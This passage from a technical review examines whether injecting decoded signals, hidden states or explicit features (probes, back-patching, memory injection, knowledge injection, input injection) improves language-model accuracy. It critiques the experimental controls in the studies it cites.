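In the most selective version, a separately trained grader of reasoning steps decided when to consult the probe. This version intervened on 14% of problems, and the original answer was wrong on 51% of those, compared with 21% in a version that intervened on nearly every problem of one benchmark. The selective version was therefore good at finding errors, but accuracy on the problems it selected rose by only 0.22 points, or 0.03 points over the whole set.

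The small average combines larger changes in both directions. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points on the 28 problems where all five original attempts had agreed on a wrong answer, but fell by 13.8 points on the 135 where all five had been right. Luo and colleagues suggest that a question implies doubt, and that the model treats this doubt as feedback even when its solution is correct.

Both numbers probably exaggerate the effect of the questions. When a problem's five answers are all right or all wrong, its score can move in only one direction on another run. Rerunning the same problems without any questions would therefore produce some of the same pattern, and the comparison doesn't include such a rerun.

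The inserted text also rarely contained a correction. Luo and colleagues sorted 472 of the second model's answers by searching for typical phrases. About 25% confirmed the first model's reasoning and 6% corrected it, while most fitted neither category. When both models have the same weights and see the same problem, the second has no more information about the right answer than the first.

### Statements of confidence

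A probe's estimate of whether an answer is right could also go into the prompt as a number. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, show that the wording alone can make results worse. They chose the confidence levels in advance and used the same ones for every question, rather than deriving them from the models' hidden states.

The study tested factual knowledge by giving models several complete sentences, such as one that correctly named the country where a person died and others that named different countries. The sentence a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. Putting "I'm 25% confident that" in front of every sentence gives no hint about which is true, but it lowered gemma-7b's accuracy by 15.0 points, the largest drop in the study.

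This model lost 13.0 points with "0% confident" and 12.9 with "100% confident", so nearly all of the loss came from the phrase rather than the number. The number mattered more for the instruction-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which lost 13.1 points at 0% and 3.5 at 100%. Single words were less harmful. For gemma-7b, the loss was 5.4 points with "possibly" and 3.2 with "certainly".

These losses may not carry over to an ordinary prompt, because scoring whole sentences is different from asking a model a question. They do show that an accurate decoded confidence could still lower accuracy once it is put into words.

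### Insertions with no content at all

Some methods insert trained vectors among the word vectors at the input, where every layer can process them as it does text. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tested whether the content of such vectors matters by replacing them with random vectors of typical size. With vectors from three training methods, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored 72.3%, 74.1% and 72.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With random vectors in the same places, it scored 75.1%, 73.8% and 73.7%.

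Random replacements preserved the accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the trained methods work because they insert vectors. The model scored 73.0% with no vectors, so training had produced almost no gain. The vectors could still affect the model's output. For one method, raising the learning rate a thousandfold during training produced vectors that cut accuracy from 72.3% to 4.2%.

In other settings, random vectors had large effects. The base version of the same model scored 34.4% when the prompt used a chat format that the model had not been trained on. Adding random vectors to the start of the prompt raised this to 61.6%, about the same as the 61.4% it scored with plain text. Adding random vectors to the end of a plain-text prompt lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter base model from 72.2% to 55.6%. An insertion that carries no information can therefore greatly raise or lower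 accuracy, depending on the model and the format.

Testing only on a model's errors makes this problem worse. The researchers collected 32,737 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved at most once in four attempts. On new attempts, the model was right 5.5% of the time without random vectors and 17.5% of the time with them. On all of MATH-500, the vectors changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points. The difference is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose problems the model had failed without the vectors. An experimenter who tested a decoded signal only on such problems could easily mistake the same effect for a correction.

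### Controls for a prompt experiment

To show that a decoded signal helps because of what it says, an experiment needs at least three comparisons besides the unchanged prompt:

- **Wrong content in the same format.** If the signal is an alarm, the experimenter can give the same number of warnings to randomly chosen prompts.
- **A neutral filler of the same length, in the same place.** For a question about the lock, this could be a repeat of "mutex: queue", which is true but irrelevant. In the binding study, the decoded pairing beat the wrong pairing by 30 points on average. Some of that difference is harm from the wrong pairing, and only a neutral line could show how much.
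- **An uninformed retry.** The model gets the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation, but no signal. A model that always outputs its most likely token will repeat its answer if the prompt is unchanged, so the retry needs random sampling or different wording.

As with additive injection, the experiment needs a gold-target control and a probe-alone baseline. In the lock and mutex task, a text search for the line that begins with "lock:" is an even simpler baseline, since it would find the answer without a probe. All conditions should run on every prompt, including those the model already gets right, because otherwise the experiment can't detect correct answers that the inserted text makes wrong.

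## Can a signal be present but arrive too late to be used?

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. If the model answers immediately, it has to recall both facts in a single pass through its layers. Suppose layers 5 to 15 can look up people's spouses, but "John Lennon" only forms at layer 20. A probe could decode the name there, but the layers that could have used it have already run. Injecting the name again at layer 20 would not help, but injecting it at layer 4 might.

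Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six models. They built 82,020 two-step questions and removed those that a model could answer from only part of the question, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". From the rest, they collected questions where the model answered each step correctly on its own but got the two-step question wrong.

They used a technique from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) to find out when each name forms. The technique copies a hidden state into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe what the state contains. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right, and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. The gap was smaller in the other models, and in two of the six the name appeared slightly earlier when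 the answer was wrong. These measurements alone are weak evidence that lateness causes the errors.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving early layers a second chance. Their method, *back-patching*, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one position after a late layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, stopping at an early layer, such as layer 5.
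3. Replace the hidden state at the same position with the saved one.
4. Run the remaining layers as usual and let the model answer.

In this example, layers 6 to 20 process a state that has already been through them once. The method needs no probe, because it copies the whole state and not a decoded part of it. These are the shares of wrong answers that it corrected:

| Model | State replaced at the end of "Imagine" | State replaced at the last token |
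|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 63% | 62% |

A question counts as corrected if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each of 496 attempts had an independent 1-in-500 chance of hitting the right answer by luck, 63% of questions would count as corrected. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so real attempts are far from independent and luck probably contributes much less than that. Still, the correction rates show only what back-patching could achieve if someone knew the best pair for every question. Biran and colleagues also report that 100% of the questions the model already got right stayed right, but under the same rule this requires only one harmless pair per question.

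The pattern of successes fits the explanation given by Biran and colleagues. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. However, long jumps also disturb the network more, which produces a wider variety of answers, some of them right by chance. Repeating every patch with a state from an unrelated question would measure this effect, but the published rates don't include that control. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical method unless the layers can be chosen in advance, and that prompting the model to reason in writing would work far better.

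Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier tried a similar repair on Vicuna 13B. From 1,104 two-step questions, they kept the 46 where the model answered each step correctly on its own. For a question about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic, they took the hidden state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 19.57% (9 questions) to 50% (23 questions). Here too, a question counted as correct if any pair of layers gave the right answer, which allows up to 1,600 attempts per question in a 40-layer model. The experimenters also had to know where each question divides into two steps.

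Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared this with adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which gave 35.71% accuracy. The model could write only 20 tokens, hardly enough to reason and then answer. No number of right answers out of 46 gives 35.71%, so this figure must come from a different number of questions (15 out of 42 would fit). They present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to written reasoning.

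### Redundant at one layer, new at another

By the data processing inequality, a late state contains no information about the answer that isn't already in the early states at all positions taken together. But an early layer has fixed weights and can do only one layer of processing. The name "John Lennon" may be implicit in the early states but unusable until several layers have processed it. Inserting the name at an early layer therefore supplies something that layer could not compute, whereas it is redundant at a later layer where the name is already explicit.

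A redundancy test should therefore use the hidden state at the layer that will receive the signal as its baseline, not the state at the layer the probe read. A signal from layer 20 could add nothing to the state at layer 20 but a great deal to the state at layer 4. However, the frozen early layers may not be able to use the signal in the form in which a late layer stores it.

### Training a path back to the lower layers

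One way to avoid searching for the right pair of layers is to train a connection that selects what to send back. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, first run the model as usual and save all its hidden states. In the added step, a low layer searches the saved states of higher layers at every position it may attend to. If $h_{\text{low}}$ and $h_{\text{high}}$ are the two sets of states, the result is

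$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{low}} W_Q\, (h_{\text{high}} W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_{\text{high}} W_V W_O,$$

where the $W$ matrices are trained and $d'$ is the size of the vectors being compared. The softmax turns the comparisons into weights that determine how much to take from each saved state. Yu and colleagues add $B$ to the low layer's input and run the model again.

They trained this connection at layer 6 of four models and tested it on the two-step questions of Biran and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, and from 6.5–8.8% to 37.0–42.7% in the other three. Unlike the back-patching rates, these figures come from one answer per question. But the baseline models had no training on the task, so some of the gain may come from the training examples rather than the path between layers. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary add-on of the same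 size, trained on the same examples.

An experiment on adding numbers has a better comparison. Transformers trained from scratch reached 83.8% accuracy with one layer, 92.5% with two layers, and 93.8% with one layer plus back attention. The back-attention model has 56.7% of the two-layer model's parameters but does roughly as much computation, because it runs its single layer twice. The result suggests that a second pass can replace a second layer, though a one-layer model that ran twice without the trained connection might have gained much of the same benefit.

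Yu and colleagues only partly agree that models recall the second fact too late. They gave Llama 2 7B 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model preferred the right answer (Leopold) 52.3% of the time, the intermediate person (Mozart's mother, Maria) 42.4%, and Mozart's own spouse 5.3%. When it preferred the mother, it had drawn heavily on the late-layer state at the word "mother". That state raised Leopold's score somewhat, but raised Maria's more.

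So a correctly decoded intermediate answer could do harm if an experimenter injects it in the wrong place. Adding "Maria" near the end of the network would strengthen the answer competing with "Leopold", while adding it at a low layer would give the network a chance to look up her spouse. In one example that Yu and colleagues examined, the trained connection similarly took the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30 and sent them to layer 6 at the last token.

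### Whether the steps happen in order

The timing explanation assumes that a network finds the intermediate answer before the final one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with up to four steps, using the same decoding technique as Biran and colleagues. It compared the layer where the final answer first became readable at the last token with the layer where the first intermediate name became readable at the subject of the question. Among questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and where both could be decoded, the final answer became readable first in 37.2% of those with two steps, 46.0% of those with three and 69.8% of those with four.

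Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall many associated facts at once, including likely final answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. On this account, back-patching works by feeding a late state into the shallow layers, which makes them more likely to recall the right answer, rather than by restarting a fixed sequence of steps. They offer this as a reinterpretation and ran no new back-patching experiments.

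Liu and colleagues' evidence against a fixed order is mixed. In GPT-J-6B, the other model they tested, the first intermediate name still appeared well before the final answer on four-step questions, at layer 5.4 on average compared with 9.5. The decoding technique can also produce common names, such as those of countries, by chance when it reads a shallow layer. The inversion in Llama 3 remained when they tried to filter out unreliable readings, but one filter shrank the average gap on four-step questions from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

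An answer that becomes readable early may also have little effect. Early answers were most common in Llama 3, which seemed to depend on them less than GPT-J did. When Liu and colleagues corrupted shallow states at the last few tokens, the damage was large in GPT-J but much smaller in Llama 3, where corrupting the subject mattered more.

Under both accounts, sending a late state to an early layer can help, so the success of back-patching doesn't show which account is right. A better test would be to take the late state from "The performer of Imagine is", which should contain John Lennon's name but no request for a spouse, and insert it into the full question. If this corrected as many answers as ordinary back-patching, the early layers probably lacked the intermediate name. If only the state from the full question worked, the late layers had probably already begun to recall the final answer.

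### Adding a missing recall step

*Memory injection* supplies the intermediate fact from a second prompt. An implicit prompt might ask for "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", while an explicit one names John Lennon. The experimenter subtracts the hidden state for the implicit prompt from the state for the explicit prompt at the same layer $\ell$, and adds the difference back with strength $\tau$:

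$$h'_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{implicit}} + \tau\,(h_\ell^{\text{explicit}} - h_\ell^{\text{implicit}}).$$

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia et al., 2026) tested an existing version of this method on larger models, using questions from the 2WikiMultiHop dataset. The average probability of the right answer rose from 1.3% to 8.3% in LLaMA 3 8B and from 2.9% to 14.6% in LLaMA 3 70B, so it was still unlikely after injection. These results use the best layer and injection strength, but the same setting had to work for all the questions, which is much stricter than choosing a pair of layers for each. The method had no real effect in GPT-2, because the explicit prompts worked slightly worse than the implicit ones to begin with.

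On an easier set of handwritten questions, injection raised the 8B model's probability of the right answer from 43.0% to 60.5%, the same as with the explicit prompt. Pettyjohn and colleagues consider this consistent with restoring a missing recall step. But the best setting was at the final layer with strength $\tau = 1$, where the formula gives exactly $h_\ell^{\text{explicit}}$. Injection therefore produced the explicit prompt's answer because it replaced the state almost at the end of the network with the state from that prompt. We can learn little from this about whether the network can carry out the second step once it has the first fact.

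The 2WikiMultiHop result is more informative, because the best setting for the 8B model was in the middle of the network, at layer 17 with strength 4. This setting gave the right answer a probability of 8.3%, compared with 5.6% for the explicit prompt. Injecting at the final layer with the same strength achieved only 34% of the maximum gain. Pettyjohn and colleagues also chose a layer without trying them all. They trained decoders to turn each layer's hidden states into word predictions, then picked the layer where the explicit and implicit prompts differed most in the decoded probability of the right answer. Injecting there achieved 61% of the maximum gain.

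Injecting at a middle layer may work better because later layers can still use the added fact, as the timing explanation predicts, or because they can dampen an injection that is too strong. At strength 4, injecting at the final layer changed the model's most likely next word in 95% of examples, compared with 83% at the chosen middle layer. In the 70B model, the best layers were very close to the end, which does not support the idea that the fact arrived too late.

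Memory injection also requires someone to write a prompt that states the missing fact, so it is closer to a gold-target control than to re-injecting something the network computed itself.

### States from written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can carry an intermediate result forward as text, so every layer can process it at the next token. A model told to answer directly never computes the hidden states for that written reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested whether inserting one of those states would make up for their absence. They ran each question with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and saved the hidden state at every written token. Then they ran the question again, asking for only the answer, and replaced the state at the end of the prompt with one of the saved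 states from the same layer.

They repeated this for each saved state on 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B led to the right answer. Without replacement, the models answered 46% and 52% of questions correctly, so inserting a randomly chosen state from the written reasoning would make them much less accurate. Some of the states that worked may have come from just before the model wrote the answer and contained little more than the next word. But others came from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, so the final written answer doesn't always reflect the information available earlier in the reasoning.

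Mehrafarin and Konstas then averaged the states that worked for each question, subtracted half the average of those that didn't, and turned the direct prompt's state to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, higher than the 69% and 77% with full written reasoning. The models wrote about 19 tokens per question, a tenth as many as before.

These directions depend on the true answers, because Mehrafarin and Konstas used those answers to decide which states had worked. For a yes-or-no question, a couple of hundred states will often include some that lead to "yes" and some that lead to "no". Selecting the states that lead to the true answer can amount to telling the model what to say. The models also wrote short calculations where a task needed them, so some of the gain over direct answering may come from the extra written steps.

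Two further tests removed this advantage, and the gain disappeared. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task left Llama at 46% and lowered Qwen from 52% to 50%. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy was the same as without any intervention. Their first attempt at prediction may have been too weak. So far, though, only directions built from the written reasoning and the right answer have helped.

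### States from another model

A hidden state from a second network might be more likely to contain new information. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map to translate the hidden states of Pythia-160M into those of Pythia-410M. After rescaling to equal length, the translated states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They then inserted the translated states two-thirds of the way through the larger model while it answered 396 multi-step questions.

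| Change to the larger model's hidden states | Responses containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Translated states added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Replaced with translated states | 0.3% |
| Replaced with translated states, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Replaced with translated states from other questions | 0.6% |
| Replaced with random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |
| Replaced with its own states | 8.8% |

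Adding the translated states made no reliable difference (the 95% interval for the change was −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points). Replacing the model's own states with them removed nearly all of its ability to answer, and translated states from the right question were hardly better than those from the wrong one. Putting the model's own states back changed nothing, which rules out a simple fault in the code that inserts states.

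The transfer had little chance of helping in this experiment. Both models received the full question and its context, so the smaller one had no extra information to pass on, and nothing suggests that it was better at the task. The larger model got fewer than one answer in ten right, with or without the transfer. The translated vectors also had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the hidden states they were meant to influence. If Zhang and Xin added them without rescaling, they changed the hidden state by at most about 1% of its length.

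Hidden states at the same layer often share most of their direction, so the high cosine similarity is less impressive than it looks. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments on Qwen, the average states that did and did not lead to the right answer had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Pointing the direct prompt's state towards one gave 82% accuracy, and towards the other, 16%. A translation can therefore closely match the overall direction of a hidden state and still miss the small part that determines the answer.

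## Does training with an explicit feature help if the network already encodes it?

A frozen network may benefit from a decoded signal because its weights use that signal poorly. A network in training can correct its weights, so giving it a feature it already encodes should add very little, just as a trainable linear reader gains nothing from a linear probe's raw score. Any benefit would have to come from the limits of training, which uses finite data and doesn't always find the best weights.

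Few experiments train a network on signals decoded from its own hidden states. Most use features from an outside source, such as a grammar parser, that overlap with what the network encodes. These features are more likely to help than decoded signals, because the outside source may also supply information the network lacks.

### Grammar in BERT

Language software traditionally began by parsing each sentence, for example by finding the subject of each verb, and built later steps on the result. BERT learned mainly by filling in missing words, without any grammatical labels. Yet its hidden states encode parts of speech, and a linear transformation of its word vectors approximately reproduces the distances between words in a parse tree, according to evidence reviewed by Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*

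Glavaš and Vulić tested whether explicit parsing still helps by attaching a parser to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model, and training the whole network on sentences with hand-labelled grammar. RoBERTa learned to link 90.5% of English words to the word they depend on, with the right type of link. The researchers then replaced the parser with a classifier and trained the network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, recognise paraphrases or answer questions about social situations. For comparison, they trained the same networks on these tasks without the parsing step.

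Training on parsing gave limited and inconsistent gains, and only when multilingual models were trained on a task in English and tested on it in another language. Extra training on word prediction gave comparable gains, so the grammatical labels may not have mattered. Training on parsing also barely changed the internal representations of models pretrained on enough text, as one would expect if they already encoded the grammar.

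But these tasks may not require much grammar. Glavaš and Vulić cite evidence that BERT often makes similar predictions when a sentence's words are shuffled. A feature can fail to help because the network already has it or because the task doesn't need it, and accuracy scores look the same in both cases.

*Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders* (Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues, 2020) included tasks that clearly depend on sentence structure. It introduced grammar during pretraining, using a "teacher" model that builds a parse tree as it predicts words. For each missing word, BERT learned from an equal mixture of the true word and the teacher's probabilities. In "The dogs by the window [blank] the cat", the true word might be "chase". The teacher also gives some probability to other plural verbs, such as "fight", and little to singular ones, even though the nearest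 noun, "window", is singular.

The resulting model's error rate was 2% to 21% lower than standard BERT's on six tasks with structured outputs, such as parsing and working out who did what to whom. A teacher without parse trees gave no such gains and mostly made BERT worse, so the gains depended on the trees. On GLUE, a broad set of language-understanding tasks, the average score fell from 80.3 to 80.0, but the score on the one task about grammatical acceptability rose from 53.1 to 55.3.

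The largest improvement came from a linear probe that predicted each word's grammatical category from frozen hidden states. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 95.2%, a 21% reduction in error. Errors fell by only 2% to 8% when the researchers fine-tuned BERT or trained a larger model on top of it. In parsing, the reduction was 16% with a twentieth of the labelled sentences and 7.6% with all of them. Both patterns suggest that a trainable model with enough examples learns most of what the explicit signal would have taught it, although the difference between the probe and the other models may also reflect their different tasks.

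Semantic relations, such as which noun a verb's action affects, are harder for a probe to read from RoBERTa than grammar is. Supplying a parser's graph of these relations during fine-tuning has improved GLUE results, which is consistent with the graph being less redundant with what the network already encodes.

### Random knowledge

Similar research gives networks facts from a database. For example, if a sentence mentions a company, the system finds the company's entry and adds the facts to the text or to the hidden states. Many such systems have outperformed networks without the facts, but that comparison doesn't show that the content of the facts caused the improvement.

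Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran the control that studies of prompts also need. They repeated five injection methods with randomly chosen facts in place of matching ones, and for three of them also tried random numbers. Each network received the same kind of input in training and in testing. These are some of the results, as F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds:

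| Method and task | No injection | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| K-BERT, financial terms | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| ERNIE, types of entity | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| ERNIE, relations between entities | 66.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 | not tested |
| LUKE, reading comprehension | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
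| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 | not tested |

Across 12 datasets, adding matching facts helped no more than adding random ones. K-BERT gained 1.5 points on medical terms with matching facts and 1.4 with random facts, so little of the gain seems to come from medical knowledge.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the injected material acts like noise, which can improve training by making a network less dependent on details of its examples. However, their scores without injection come from earlier papers, so other differences in training could explain part of the gain. For LUKE, they use BERT's score as the one without injection, although LUKE is built on RoBERTa. ERNIE and LUKE also learned about entities during pretraining, and fine-tuning with random facts would not necessarily remove that knowledge. The matching facts might therefore repeat what the networks had already learned.

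The published tables also contain an error. In the comparison with random numbers, the scores given for ERNIE and LUKE with random facts are identical to those given elsewhere for matching facts. The two sets of scores are so close that the error hardly affects the conclusion, but it makes the exact differences unreliable.

Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that a network trained with matching facts ignores those facts. It may rely on them, while a network trained with random facts relies on the text and performs equally well. Training a network with matching facts and then testing it with random ones would show whether it depends on the matching facts. Fu and colleagues changed the facts in both training and testing, which shows only whether matching facts can produce a better network.

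They did find one kind of fact whose content mattered. For each entity, they supplied only its name, its type and a broader concept, such as "Grumpy Cat cat animal". On FewRel, a test of identifying the relation between two entities, this gave an F1 score of 87.3, compared with 83.4 for random facts and 84.9 for no injection. The difference from random facts was only 0.4 points on the entity-type task. It was 5.5 points on the other relation task, but the scores with random facts varied too much between runs for that figure to be reliable.

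Fu and colleagues attribute the success to a smaller and cleaner set of facts. An entity's type may also be especially useful for recognising relations, and BERT may not encode the type of an obscure name. In either case, the network could not get the same benefit from its pretraining and the text alone.

### Features a network can ignore

As some of the probing experiments showed, an input that adds nothing can still lower accuracy. One way to limit this is a *gate*, a learned weight that determines how much of the feature to let through. If $h$ is the network's representation of the text and $v$ is a vector computed from the extra feature, the classifier receives

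$$h' = h + g\,v.$$

When the gate $g$ is zero, the feature has no effect.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, used a gate of this kind to detect arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets. In one example, the writer refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have children one day, but doesn't state the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. The extra discourse features, which a parser derived from the text, described how the parts of a tweet relate to each other, for example whether one part evaluates or explains another. People labelled a second set of features, which marked common themes such as distrust of experts.

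These are the scores on 148 test tweets, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for tweets with and without an unstated part:

| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None (always choosing the more common answer) | 0.398 |
| Discourse features alone | 0.607 |
| Word and character counts | 0.554 |
| Word and character counts with discourse features | 0.605 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned transformer | 0.671 |
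| The same, with gated discourse features | 0.667 |
| The same, with gated themes | 0.650 |

The discourse features predicted the answer far better than chance. They seemed to help a simple classifier that counted words, though not by a statistically significant amount, and did not help a transformer that could read the text. This fits the redundancy argument, because the parser's only input was the text. The themes came from human readers, so they could have contained information that the transformer lacked, but they didn't help it either.

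The gate lets the network ignore a useless feature, but training may not teach it to do so. The themes gave the best cross-validation score of any configuration on the training tweets, then failed on the test tweets. The test set had only 148 tweets, so a real gain of a few points could also have gone unnoticed. Annotators disagreed on 37% of the tweets, so even a useful feature may have had little room to raise the score. Adding a feature known to predict the answer would have shown whether the gated network could benefit from one.

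As in parsing, the effect depended on the amount of data. With 300 training tweets, the discourse features made training steadier. As the number grew to 1,334, the gated model became slightly worse, and Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that the transformer was learning the same information from the text. To check, they trained probes for several discourse patterns before and after fine-tuning. The probes' scores rose by up to 0.061, but scores for random labels shifted by up to 0.038, so this is only weak evidence that the transformer had learned the patterns for itself.

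### Position, noise and time

Engineers often give a network a quantity that it could work out from its input. The position of each word is an example. In a model that reads from left to right, suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far, and that the token marking the start of the text contributes 1 while all others contribute 0. At position $t$, the head's output is

$$\frac{1 + 0 + \dots + 0}{t} = \frac{1}{t},$$

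which identifies the position. Left-to-right models trained without explicit positions do learn to track them, and they predict text about as well as standard models. In some tests they also handle texts longer than those in training better than models with explicit positions do.

BERT can't use this method, because each word can attend to all the words before and after it. Without explicit positions, shuffling the input would just shuffle the output vectors, and "dog" would have the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Explicit positions are therefore indispensable in BERT, even though they are nearly redundant in the other design. A probe would easily decode position from a trained BERT model, but only because the model received position as an input.

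Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove noise from pictures and usually receive the noise level as a separate input. But the thousands of noisy values in a picture together reveal that level quite precisely. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, a network that could separate the noise perfectly from the picture could estimate the noise level to within about $1/\sqrt{2 \times 3072}$, or 1.3%. Training without the explicit noise level makes most of these models only slightly worse, and it improves a few.

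Some language models use a similar process. They start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill these in over several steps. In training, each of the $L$ tokens in a text $x_0$ becomes a blank with probability $s$, independently of its content. If the partly blank text $x_s$ has $m$ blanks, then for any original text that matches the visible words,

$$p(x_s \mid x_0, s) = s^m (1-s)^{L-m}.$$

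This value is the same for every matching text, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. Adding $s$ to the input would not improve the predictions of an ideal predictor that already has the partly blank text.

*Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, represent their progress internally even though they never receive it as an input. At every layer of LLaDA, a small neural network trained as a probe could explain more than half of the variation in the share of the answer already filled in, using a single token's hidden state. Shifting the hidden states near the end of the network towards a later stage made the model more confident, and shifting them towards an earlier stage made it less confident. Random shifts of the same size had no consistent effect. The last layers can therefore use the signal, but the study includes no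 model trained with an explicit time input, so it can't show whether adding that input would improve the answers.

When Rulli and colleagues applied the shift early in LLaDA, at layer 6, it had little effect. Over the later layers, the probe readings drifted back until they almost matched those of the undisturbed model. The researchers conclude that the network repeatedly recalculates its progress and corrects the error. This is better evidence of correction than the unchanged answers in the medical triage study, because the probes tracked the signal from layer to layer. But each layer also adds to the residual stream, so the readings may have drifted back partly because the shift became too small relative to the rest of the stream for the later probes to detect. Either way, an explicit signal added early may not last if the network has its own source for the same quantity.

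### Supervising the hidden state

A decoded feature can also serve as a training target. In Zahorodnii (2025), *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state at each time step, learned to predict what would happen next in the game Flappy Bird. It saw only a compressed version of 180 distance measurements. During training, linear probes tried to read the bird's height, speed and angle from the hidden state, and the network's loss included their error:

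$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{probe}}.$$

Zahorodnii trained 20 networks for each value of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 64, the prediction loss fell in both training and testing, even though prediction made up a shrinking share of the training objective. A network with this supervision did about as well as one twice its size without it.

Adding a second training objective can't lower the smallest prediction loss a network can reach, because training on prediction alone already optimizes for it. Probe supervision lowered the loss on the training data too, so ordinary training must have stopped short of the best weights. Supervision made better ones easier to find. It also made training more stable, with 62.5% of supervised networks with 256 hidden units finishing training without their weights diverging, compared with 10% of those trained without supervision.

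To see why this is compatible with the redundancy argument, consider how the probe's error changes the network. If $r$ is the hidden state, $f$ the true features and $W$ the probe's weights, the gradient of the extra loss for one time step is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\, \lambda \lVert Wr - f \rVert^2 = 2\lambda\, W^{\top}(Wr - f).$$

When the probe is exactly right, $Wr - f$ is zero and the supervision has no effect. Supervision changes the hidden state only to the extent that the features are missing from it or hard to decode, as they evidently were in these experiments. Even features the probes were not trained to predict, such as details of the pipes the bird must avoid, became easier to decode than in an untrained network, but only with supervision.

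The targets also came from the game itself, not from the network. If a trained network were trained further on its own probe's outputs, the probe's error would start at zero, so it wouldn't change the network. Training a new network on those outputs might still help it learn faster, but Zahorodnii didn't test that. The study also has no control with irrelevant targets, which would show how much of the benefit came from the content of the features and how much came from adding a second loss, which may stabilise training.

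### Adding the input again

In the game experiments, training led the network to encode features that had been missing from its hidden state. Information can also be present at first but become harder to use as the network keeps computing. This is a particular risk in *looped* models, which pass the hidden state through the same layers several times.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained language models with 730 million parameters to compare such designs. In one of them, eight layers first process the prompt into a representation $e$. Twelve middle layers then run eight times, starting from $e$, and eight final layers produce the output. With *input injection*, the model mixes $e$ back into the current state $z_t$ before each pass:

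$$\tilde{z}_t = \alpha \odot z_t + \delta \odot (W_{\text{in}}\, e),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are learned. In a second design, the whole stack of layers repeats four times, and injection adds the original token vectors. These are the largest changes in benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Repeated middle, no injection | Repeated middle, injection | Change | Change when the whole stack repeats |
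|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning, with worked examples) | 48.30 | 54.94 | +6.63 | +1.80 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 28.66 | 34.15 | +5.49 | +2.44 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 43.12 | 47.35 | +4.23 | +4.50 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 47.27 | 49.79 | +2.53 | +1.79 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 38.99 | 40.38 | +1.39 | +0.91 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.02 | 59.51 | −2.51 | +0.53 |
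| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 32.80 | 29.20 | −3.60 | −1.60 |
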